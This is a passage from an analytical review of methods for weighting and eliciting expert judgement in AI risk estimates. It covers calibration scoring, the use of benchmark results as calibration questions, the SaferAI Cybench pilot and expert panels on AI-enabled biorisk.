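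Equal weighting would be hard to beat if experts differed only by luck, such as being tired or getting questions that suited them. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. Shuffling keeps all the answers but removes any lasting difference between experts. If experts differed by luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

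Experts do differ in skill, at least across the questions of one sitting. This isn't quite the strong evidence against equal weights that it has been taken for, because two experts can differ in skill and still make errors that partly cancel. Dropping the weaker one can then make the average worse. Showing that weighting helps still requires a test on held-out questions.

Other reviewers are less enthusiastic. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. McAndrew and colleagues found that advanced ways of combining forecasts improve marginally on a plain average, and that researchers have not agreed on a best method. Cooke co-wrote the 33-study and 49-study tests that favour his model, but not the most extensive test. In that test, Colson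 and Cooke report, Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every way of splitting the calibration questions in 62 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. The data are also public, so sceptics can check the results.

A deeper limitation is that all of these tests use one set of calibration questions to predict performance on another, because analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions. Skill probably carries over more when the questions are similar. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored their students on technical questions but did no better on general knowledge.

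### Ten questions and one surviving expert

Few studies ask enough calibration questions to separate experts reliably. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed 45 published studies and found a median of ten questions and a maximum of 21. With so few questions, one answer can change an expert's score a lot. If one of the four true answers between expert A's 5% quantile and her median had fallen just below the 5% quantile instead, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

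Better-resourced studies have the same problem. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of using 13 of the 16. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues write that cross-validation supports the weighting method but "not a specific PW [performance-weighted] combination". It therefore wouldn't support the specific combination behind an AI risk estimate.

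Asking more questions makes overconfident experts easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. Calleo simulated experts whose 90% ranges were only 65% as wide as they should have been. Even with 30 independent questions, about a third of these experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold below which an expert is rejected as miscalibrated.

The cutoff makes the instability worse because it tends to leave only one or two experts with any weight. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, one of 15 experts, the best of a badly calibrated panel, received 98.2% of the weight although his calibration score was below 0.001. The weights show only how the experts performed relative to one another, so an analyst should publish the calibration scores next to them.

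Cooke and colleagues can answer that concentrating the weight often works. On held-out questions, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was 2.0 times that of equal weights in studies where one expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times in the others. The advantage depends on whether the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. The ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 where it was lower.

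Dropping the cutoff may be better. In Calleo's simulations, with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, pools that used the cutoff had 94% to 101% of the error of equal weights on new questions. Pools that kept every expert, still weighted by calibration times information, had 81% to 87%. Simulated experts behave more regularly than real ones, and an analyst who drops the cutoff loses the proof that experts do best by answering honestly. But that proof gives little assurance for a panel of ten people answering ten questions, because it holds only in the long run.

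### When the calibration questions are related

The chi-square calculation assumes that the calibration questions are independent, and they often aren't. Eight of the 21 calibration questions in the political violence study asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region of the world. If attacks surged worldwide that year, many of the true answers would exceed the experts' medians. An expert could then get a very low score because the calculation counted one surprise eight times.

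Calleo's paper, from October 2026, measures the problem with a design effect δ, which is 1 for independent questions and rises as they become more closely related. Dividing by it gives the effective number of questions, N ÷ δ, and a corrected score:

corrected C = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × (N ÷ δ) × I(s, p)

If δ were 2 in the invented example, the ten questions would carry as much information as five independent ones. A's calibration score would rise from 0.83 to 0.93 and B's from 0.0001 to 0.014. With the same information scores of 0.6 and 1.8, and no cutoff, B's weight would rise from 0.04% to about 4%. He would still have little influence on the combined estimate, but the evidence that he is poorly calibrated would be far weaker than it first seemed.

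In Calleo's simulations, the uncorrected test should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but with 100 closely related questions it rejected 68%. With ten equally related questions, which is closer to a typical study, it rejected 14%. Experts who were calibrated but not especially well informed fared worst, because a shared surprise affects more of their answers.

Calleo could estimate how related the questions were in only three real studies, all of which repeat questions across regions and periods. Their 21, 18 and 20 questions carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. He also tested the effect of setting δ to 2 in all 45 studies. The share of experts who look overconfident or otherwise miscalibrated, with calibration scores below 0.05, would fall from 75% to 53%. More than 5% of the weight would shift between experts in 44% of the studies, but the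 top-weighted expert would change in only 9%.

The correction is limited because all the experts face one set of true answers. If most of those answers turn out higher than an expert expected, she may be biased, or one surprise may have affected all the answers, and no formula can fully separate the two explanations using the data. In Calleo's three case studies, the estimated δ depended partly on a limit he had to impose on how far the relatedness could extend. Under different reasonable choices, the same expert sometimes passed the 0.05 threshold and sometimes failed it.

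In the simulations, pools weighted by the corrected scores forecast about as well as uncorrected pools or slightly worse, because the experts whose classical scores were too low mostly performed poorly anyway. Calleo therefore recommends using the correction as a sensitivity check and reporting the effective number of questions next to the actual number.

Correlation between questions also matters when choosing them for an AI panel. If they all concern one new model's test scores and the model is stronger than expected, the true answers will all tend to be higher than expected. Adding more such questions soon stops helping. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent questions.

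## Using AI test results as calibration questions

Organisers of an AI risk panel can take their calibration questions from tests of AI models. The experts predict benchmark scores or trial results that they haven't seen, and the organisers then weight each expert's estimates of harm by the accuracy of those predictions. Testers publish new results frequently, so a panel could collect ten or twenty scored answers within months.

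### Choosing the questions

A calibration question should come from the same field as the target question, because an expert who is reliable on one subject may be unreliable on another. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* reports this for language models, where separate weights for each subject worked better than one overall weight when a model failed only in some subjects.

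The experts also must not know the answer. This is hard to ensure in AI, because the people who know most about a model often work for its developer or test it before release. Organisers would have to excuse them from questions about that model.

The answer to a calibration question should be available before the panel's estimate is due, and one unexpected result should not determine the answers to several questions. Calleo points out that analysts often choose calibration questions from the same measurement campaign as the targets because those are the most relevant, and that this also makes them related. More relevant questions are therefore often less independent.

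The answer to a question about an AI test can also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the survey gave a starting score of about 25%, from OpenAI's own test of its o3 model. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was about 18.7%, and the final answer came from Epoch AI's own tests. For OSWorld, a test of computer use, Epoch AI corrected the year's best score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. An expert whose range ended at 70% would have been right before the correction and wrong after it. A good question therefore specifies the version of the test, the tester and the date.

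### Five draft questions for a cyber panel

Suppose the target question is again how many of 100 attempts at one type of cyberattack would succeed if the criminals had a certain AI model. These five invented questions could serve for calibration:

| Draft question | Same field? | Unknown to the experts? | Resolved soon? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What share of a public cyber benchmark will the best model solve by 31 March 2027? | Partly: model skill only | Yes, unless a developer's staff have seen the score | Within six months | No: a strong new model raises most scores |
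| What share of a private benchmark did a named model solve in last month's test? | Partly: model skill only | Yes, except to the testers | At once | No: same reason |
| In a finished but unpublished trial, what share of novices with AI completed a simulated attack? | Closely | Yes, except to the trial's staff | At once | Partly |
| In how many of 50 test runs did security software detect an AI agent on a simulated network? | Closely: includes defence | Yes, except to the testers | At once | Partly |
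| How many ransomware attacks will a named security company count in the first quarter of 2027? | Closely, but not specific to AI | Yes | By about May 2027 | Mostly |

The public benchmark question costs almost nothing, but it may not show which experts forecast better. On Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, the best model had solved 82% of the tasks by the end of 2025, which leaves little room for forecasts to be wrong. A harder private benchmark would leave more room for error.

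The trial question is closer to the target because the result depends on people as well as on the AI model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing trial results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model. Organisers could use the same results to score experts. But trials are slow and expensive, and several questions about one trial would be closely related.

The detection question tests knowledge of defences, which an expert on AI models may lack. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and the risk field are rare. An expert who does well on the benchmark questions but badly on the detection question would probably be a poor judge of how often real attacks succeed.

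The ransomware count is the only one of the five questions that concerns real attacks, though it is not an AI test. It also depends less on how strong the next model turns out to be. However, the count changes with what victims report, and an expert could predict it well without knowing anything about AI.

Five questions are too few to weight the experts by. The organisers would need two questions of each type just to match the median of ten in the studies that Calleo reanalysed.

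### How well experts have forecast AI results

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters for predictions about threats to humanity and for many shorter-range forecasts. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI tests:

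| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the domain experts. Both were also too optimistic about climate technology, but there the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. An analyst would therefore give the experts more weight than the superforecasters if the calibration questions were about AI, but less if they were about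 climate technology, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-run questions. The AI result also rests on little evidence, because the four outcomes largely reflect one surprise, how fast language models improved.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Organisers of an AI panel could enter a trend line as an extra "expert" to check whether the real experts know anything the trend doesn't show. In this tournament, combining many people's forecasts mattered far more than choosing the right group. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

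The Institute's later panel also forecast too little progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Institute asked the panel to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

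The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out in a comment under the Institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time by luck alone, and the question was about the best of many models, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The benchmark's problems also change over time, so later models may score lower on later sets. The forecast was still too low, but organisers shouldn't take away most of an expert's weight over three programming problems.

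Another wave of the panel, in April and May 2026, included a question that nearly resolved while the survey was still open. It asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered after that had an advantage, so organisers need to record when each answer arrives.

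Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts were almost exact for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88%, against an actual score of 80.9%), and too low for OSWorld and Cybench. Some respondents also gave 80% ranges, which contained the true score roughly 80% of the time across the five benchmarks, as well-calibrated ranges should. Most respondents came to the survey through social media and an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they may not resemble the specialists on a risk panel.

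The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some respondents had expected developers to withhold high scores, because strong results on a hacking test would attract scrutiny. A question about the best published score therefore also tests whether an expert can predict what companies will disclose, which has little to do with whether attacks succeed.

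### Does the skill carry over to judging harm?

The best argument for using AI test results as calibration questions applies to forecasts for a future date. The probability of an AI-enabled disaster by 2030 depends partly on what models can do by then, and someone who consistently underestimates progress will probably underestimate that part of the risk. This advantage disappears if the question already states the capability. When Murray and colleagues ask what criminals could do with a model that solves a given task, an expert needs to know about criminals and defences, and no longer has to predict whether such a model will exist.

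Overconfidence may carry over between subjects more readily than knowledge, since a person who gives overly narrow ranges on one subject may do the same on another. However, while the 80% ranges in Epoch AI's review were roughly calibrated for benchmark scores, only 58% of those for the combined revenue of three AI companies contained the true figure. The median forecast was $16 billion and the true figure was $30.4 billion. This is only one question, and an unexpected boom could explain the result, but it suggests that good ranges for test scores don't guarantee good ranges for real-world effects.

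People who expect the same score can also disagree about what it means. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes superforecasters who expected AI to reach a human-level score on a forecasting benchmark early but argued that this would mean little in practice. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that view, but the two opinions are consistent. METR (2025) also reports significant disagreement about what measurements of AI research ability imply. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate on the benchmarks, so weights based on that accuracy would hardly have favoured either group.

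The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. It concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

This doesn't prove that the skill fails to carry over. The Institute tested whether accurate forecasters gave higher or lower risk estimates, and nobody knows yet whether their estimates were better. If the accurate forecasters clustered around the true risk while the others scattered evenly above and below it, the correlation would also be zero. Luck could also hide a real link. If half the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, just below the 0.15 or so needed for significance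 with 169 people. The tournament also compared forecasts a few years ahead with risks over most of a century, and skill might carry over better to estimates of harm within the next year.

Still, anyone who wants to weight experts' harm estimates by how well they predict benchmark scores needs evidence that this improves the estimates, and the tournament doesn't provide it. Organisers could test this in smaller steps, by checking whether people who predict benchmark scores well also predict trial results well, and then whether they predict counts of real attacks well. If skill at predicting benchmark scores doesn't carry over to tr

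ials, it is unlikely to carry over to catastrophes.

### When accurate forecasters disagree about harm

Weighting moves a panel's average only if the experts with more weight give different answers from the rest. For n experts whose weights add up to one,

weighted average = plain average + n × covariance between weight and estimate

If accuracy is unrelated to the harm estimates, the covariance is zero apart from chance, and so is the expected change. But the weighted average depends on fewer people, which makes it less stable. In the earlier example of ten independent experts, plain averaging reduced the standard deviation of the error from 10 percentage points to 3.2. If three of those experts receive weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest receive none, the figure rises to

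10 × √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 6.2 points

Weighting would then nearly double the error, unless the three chosen experts also judge harm better. The error would return to 3.2 only if their individual errors were about half as large as everyone else's.

Among the best-scoring fifth of forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the probabilities for a large outbreak spanned a factor of more than 70. The forecasters' record on trial results can't be used to tell whose estimate is right, so an analyst should report the whole spread as a finding and investigate what each side assumes. The analyst could still use calibration questions to exclude people whose ranges are far too narrow, and weight everyone else equally.

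### What AI risk studies do instead

No published AI risk study appears to have applied Cooke's weights to human experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) names Cooke's method as one way to gather expert opinion, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting as an established protocol in high-stakes fields.

Studies usually give experts equal weight. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises and bring in superforecasters to question their reasoning, but do not weight the experts by their exercise results. Their simulation picks one expert at random, each with an equal chance, uses that person's figures for the whole risk model, and repeats this many times. Saeri and colleagues also use equal weights. They ask experts who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them, and measure consensus by how many answers fall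 on or near the median.

Agreement among experts doesn't show that their estimates are accurate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies Murray and colleagues' method, measures how closely each expert follows the consensus, but warns that all of them might be far from the true value. It also describes one expert who gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently by overlooking it, and another who gave the same estimate regardless of how hard a task the AI could solve. If all experts are weighted equally, such answers count as much as careful ones. Organisers can catch these mistakes without calibration questions by reading the answers, but reading them won't reveal an expert whose answers are consistent but wrong.

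Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials of AI help with cyber tasks, then compare them with the results. They think this may be the least noisy check available, because AI capabilities and attacks both keep changing in data on real attacks. They intend it as a test of the risk model, but it could also test the experts. The simulation already uses one expert's figures at a time, with each expert equally likely to be picked, so Murray and colleagues could score each expert's predictions separately and give better predictors a higher chance.

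## Asking experts what a test score implies for real-world risk

Organisers can also ask experts how likely harm, or one step towards it, would be if an AI model reached a certain score. This conditional estimate is written P(harm | score), where the bar means "given". Once the model has been tested, an analyst can look up the estimate for its actual score.

With this approach, experts don't have to predict how fast AI will improve, which they have often done badly. It also makes it harder to dismiss the test as uninformative after an alarming result. But the experts still have to judge what a score implies outside the test, and in an early pilot they divided into two groups with different views on this.

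### The Cybench pilot

The AI risk organisation SaferAI ran the pilot and published it in March 2025 as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In its scenario, criminals trick staff at a large US company with targeted emails, install malware on the company's systems, and steal data or money or demand a ransom. The pilot estimated the probability of only one step, in which a group that has already got in develops and deploys its malware. SaferAI chose that step because it depends on coding, which several benchmarks measure.

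The benchmark was Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each of its 40 hacking tasks. Language models rarely solve a slow task if they fail the quicker ones, so these times give a rough order of difficulty. SaferAI picked five tasks that resemble an attacker's work, with times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each task, it asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals were to succeed with the help of a model, assuming that task was the hardest the model could solve. It told them the probability without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

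The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and answer alone, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise. Nine experts took part and seven answered for all five tasks, but SaferAI excluded two because they had misread the question. These are the final answers of the other five, with their plain average:

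| Fastest human team | Group A, expert 1 | Group A, expert 3 | Group A, expert 4 | Group B, expert 5 | Group B, expert 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% | 58% |

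SaferAI concludes that the models of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. But none of the five experts gave a final answer within 40–65% for the hardest task, since everyone in group A was above that range and everyone in group B was below it. The average of 58% also depends on how many people from each group finished. With two from group A and three from group B, it would have been about 51%.

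To use the results, an analyst needs to know the hardest task that a model can solve. In tests by the US and UK AI safety institutes, leading models of 2024 consistently solved most tasks that had taken people up to 32 minutes. A straight line between the experts' average estimates for 7 and 42 minutes gives a 33% chance of success at 32 minutes. (SaferAI instead fitted a Bayesian curve, which gives less influence to tasks on which the experts disagreed.) But in Cybench's original tests, which used a different set-up, several of the same models failed to solve any task above 11 minutes without guidance. At 11 minutes the line gives 28%. The AI's estimated contribution is therefore eight percentage points using the institutes' results, but three using Cybench's.

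### The inference gap

Both groups had the same task descriptions and assumption about what the model could do. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. It also thought that the harder tasks came close to the complications of real malware development. Group B argued that the tasks were isolated puzzles, while real attacks require handling many connected problems at once. It added that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively.

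SaferAI attributes the split to the inference gap. A simplified formula shows how much of the disagreement the gap could explain. Suppose everyone agreed that a model which really helps with attacks would raise the probability of success from 25% to 75%, and one that only solves puzzles would leave it at 25%. Then

P(success | score) = 25% + r × (75% − 25%)

where r is the probability that a model with this score really helps. For the hardest task, group A's average of 71.7% implies r = 0.93, and group B's 38% implies r = 0.26. Repeating the benchmark more carefully would not bring these values together, because nobody disputes the score. An uplift study might, since it would measure directly whether people do better with the model. SaferAI recommends such studies and writes that building more hacking puzzles "won't help".

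It isn't clear whether the two groups gave different estimates because their members already held different views or because of the discussions. SaferAI had placed colleagues in different groups, so employers don't explain the split. The split already appears in the private first estimates for the 42-minute task, which ranged from 35% to 55% in group A and from 25% to 30% in group B, but by then each group had held one discussion. When answering for the last task, an expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a task resembles a real network and less about how hard it is. If the members of each group mostly absorbed a shared argument, the five answers amount to little more than two independent opinions. More groups, or a set of experts who never discussed the tasks, would help distinguish between these explanations.

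### Conditions that experts read differently

The experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how well they could use a language model, none of which the scenario specified. The question also didn't specify whether the model could solve the task once or consistently, or how many attempts it had. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts, so one expert might say that it can solve the task and another that it can't. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data* reports that the participants answered with slightly different assumptions.

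One condition was explicit. SaferAI told the experts to assume that the criminals had full access to the model's abilities, either because they had got around its safeguards or because they had a copy of the model itself. If the probability of access is a, the overall probability of success is

P(success) = a × P(success | access) + (1 − a) × 25%

With a 50% chance of access, the figure for the hardest task falls from 58% to 42%. An analyst who applies the pilot's figures directly to a well-guarded model will therefore overstate the risk.

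The solving times were also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Some tasks take a long time because they are tedious, and others need specialist knowledge that is weak evidence of general skill. Experts 1 and 3 gave lower probabilities for the 123-minute task than for the 42-minute one. Expert 1 explained that the longer task seemed to require less creativity.

Those two decreases suggest that the experts weren't simply raising their estimates from one task to the next, but some participants said they felt pushed to because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Group B's estimates rose slightly at nearly every step, which could reflect that pressure or a sincere belief that the effects are small. Organisers could shuffle the tasks for each expert, or give different experts different tasks, and see whether the increase remains.

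The 25% baseline probably influenced the answers too. In the first round, group B gave figures such as 25.1% and 25.5%, which are hard to explain except as small adjustments to the baseline shown on screen. Any error in the forecasters' baseline would therefore have carried over into those answers.

Organisers can roughly check experts' estimates by including a condition that models have already met. Expert 4 reasoned that models could already solve tasks at the seven-minute level, so if that skill helped attackers much, the effects should have been visible in the real world. The check works only for harms that happen often enough for people to notice a change.

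### Cybench scores in 2026

The best score on Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard*, a public ranking with models up to early 2025, is 25%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks it was given, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the other five tasks for technical reasons, and it considers Cybench no longer informative enough about the strongest models. *CT0* (2026), a paper from a cybersecurity vendor, describes a similar rise on 33 of the tasks, with the best systems going from under 20% solved to more than 80% in two years, with up to three attempts per task.

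Scores still vary widely between models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for three older models that anyone can download, which solved between 17.5% and 27.5% of the 40 tasks with ten attempts at each. The pilot's table could distinguish between models at that level, but analysts still need to check how the testers graded the answers. Anthropic found that its grading had rejected some correct solutions, so some of its earlier scores may have been too low.

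The table gives the same estimate, the 58% in its bottom row, for every model that solves the whole benchmark, even if some are far more capable than others. That row doesn't strictly apply to a model that can solve harder tasks, because the experts assumed that the 330-minute task was the hardest the model could solve. If greater skill never makes criminals less likely to succeed, 58% can serve as a lower limit on what this panel would have estimated for such a model, but the panel did not say how much higher the estimate should be. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in comparisons between models. Mythos Preview is much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing ways to exploit software flaws, but on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, both models scored too close to the maximum for the difference to show.

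Testers can make the benchmark harder again. *CT0* divides the 40 tasks into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each, and the strongest model it compares scores 56.1%. But the SaferAI panel answered for whole, unguided tasks, so an analyst can't look up a subtask score in its table. The table doesn't cover newer tests either. A risk estimate based on benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which Anthropic used to compare its latest models in September 2026, would need a new panel. SaferAI's mapping covered the strongest models for little more than a year.

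Some newer tests weaken but don't remove group B's objection that models have only shown skill at isolated puzzles. External testers tried Mythos Preview before its release on cyber ranges, where an attacker has to link many steps across a network. According to Anthropic, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. However, the ranges had no active defenders, and the model failed on another range that simulated industrial equipment. The tests also don't show whether criminals could get the same performance out of the model.

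### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional estimates for a much larger question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. It asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of an epidemic in 2028. The specialists' medians, mentioned earlier, were an annual risk of 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models had gained certain capabilities. The Institute asked about 13 such conditions, each on the assumption that models had met it by the first quarter of 2026.

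One condition behind the 1.5% estimate was that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. This condition was much clearer than the one in the Cybench pilot because it specified a test, a human comparison group and a date. It also required a longer inference, from a score on a written test to an epidemic.

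The Institute also asked specialists how safeguards would change the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models' internals private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safety rules, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. These are opinions about the combined measures, not evidence that they work, but they suggest that the panel did not think better models made the higher risk unavoidable.

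The Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to find out how close models were to the threshold. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Although the panel was wrong about the date by at least five years, an analyst could still use its estimate of the risk if a model passed the test. An ordinary forecast of the risk would have depended on the mistaken date.

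That makes the 0.3% figure out of date by the panel's own reasoning. An expert's overall probability has to be an average of her probabilities with and without the condition:

P(epidemic) = P(pass) × P(epidemic | pass) + P(no pass) × P(epidemic | no pass)

If an expert puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a model passes the test, her probability of a pass can't be higher than 20%, because 20% × 1.5% already equals 0.3%. Once she learns that a model has passed, she should move to 1.5%, unless she changes her mind about what the test means. A group's medians don't have to be as consistent as one person's answers, but anyone who quotes the 0.3% as the panel's view of present risk is ignoring the fact that a model has since passed.

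After models had passed the test, Parry and colleagues asked a later panel a similar question about an outbreak in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, not the higher figure. The panels and the wording differed, so the comparison is imperfect. People may have come to think the test mattered less as they learned more about it, or they may not revise their estimates as much as they say they will. Either way, an analyst should ask the experts again once a condition comes true and publish the new answer next to the old one.

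### How far apart the answers are

The experts' answers differ widely, which the medians don't show. The 95% intervals around the medians in the Institute's charts don't measure this spread either. For Parry and colleagues' later question, a quarter of the answers were below 0.005% and a quarter were above 1%. Even the middle half of the panel therefore covered a factor of 200, which makes a fivefold increase in the median look modest.

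The ratio between an expert's risk estimates with and without a pass could still be informative. Two experts who start from 0.005% and 1% might both think that a pass makes an epidemic five times as likely. They would then agree about the effect of AI despite disagreeing about the starting risk. To check for such agreement, organisers should calculate each expert's ratio before taking a median, because the ratio of two medians can be five even if few people on the panel thought the risk would rise fivefold.

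Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, started from the result of a hypothetical trial instead of a benchmark score. He assumed that a randomised trial had found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel had judged attack plans made with AI help to be satisfactory. He then estimated the annual probability that an individual or very small group would cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his report and gave their own figures:

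| | Without these AI capabilities (90% range) | With them (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

Both central estimates rise by a factor of six or seven, but the top of each range is more than 30 times the bottom, and the ranges with and without AI overlap. The reviewers were commenting on Righetti's report and may have anchored on his numbers, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems.

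Even a trial result leaves much to judgement. Righetti's hypothetical trial, for example, could not have measured a change in the share of capable graduates who would attempt an attack in a given year. He assumed that share would double, since some people might try only if they expected to succeed.

### When a score is a sign of something else

An expert who learns that a model has passed a difficult test may conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than she thought, and raise her estimate of harm for reasons that have little to do with the skill tested. This effect alone can be large enough to produce the biosecurity panel's answers.

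Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is advancing very fast, in which case the risk of an epidemic in 2028 is 2.2%, and a 95% chance that it is advancing more slowly, with a risk of 0.2%. Her overall estimate is

0.05 × 2.2% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.3%

She thinks that a model will pass the virology test by early 2026 with a probability of 90% if progress is very fast and 2.5% if it is slower. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises her probability of very fast progress from 5% to 65%, and her estimate of the risk becomes

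0.65 × 2.2% + 0.35 × 0.2% = 1.5%

These are the panel's two medians, yet this expert doesn't believe that knowledge of virology adds anything to the risk.

Her 1.5% is the right answer for someone who wants to know how worried to be after a model passes the test. It would mislead a developer who is deciding whether to remove virology knowledge from a model, because she thinks removing it would not change the risk. The answers about safeguards have a similar weakness, since governments that require screening would probably take other precautions too. To separate the two meanings, organisers can ask experts one question about how they would estimate the risk after learning a test result, and another about how the risk would change if a single capability were added or removed and everything else stayed the same.

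The same effect makes it hard to combine conditions. The Institute thinks it likely that models have met a second of its 13 conditions, strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats. Suppose the panel's estimate for that condition alone was also 1.5%. If both results only reflect the same general progress, the risk given both is still about 1.5%. If they are independent pieces of evidence, each multiplies the odds by about five, and the risk becomes about 7%. An analyst can't tell from separate answers for each condition which case is closer to the truth, so organisers who expect models to meet several thresholds together need to ask about the combination.

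An old conditional estimate can also be hard to compare with a new one because the starting point has moved. Parry and colleagues asked what it would mean if a future repeat of the laboratory trial that the organisation Active Site ran with novices found that AI made participants five times as successful. Respondents associated this result with a doubling of the risk, whereas the earlier panel had associated a fivefold increase with models passing a written virology test. The trial may have counted for less, even though it involved real people, because models had already passed the virology test by the time of the later survey. Respondents may have included some of that progress in their starting figure, in which case their doubling would come on top of it.

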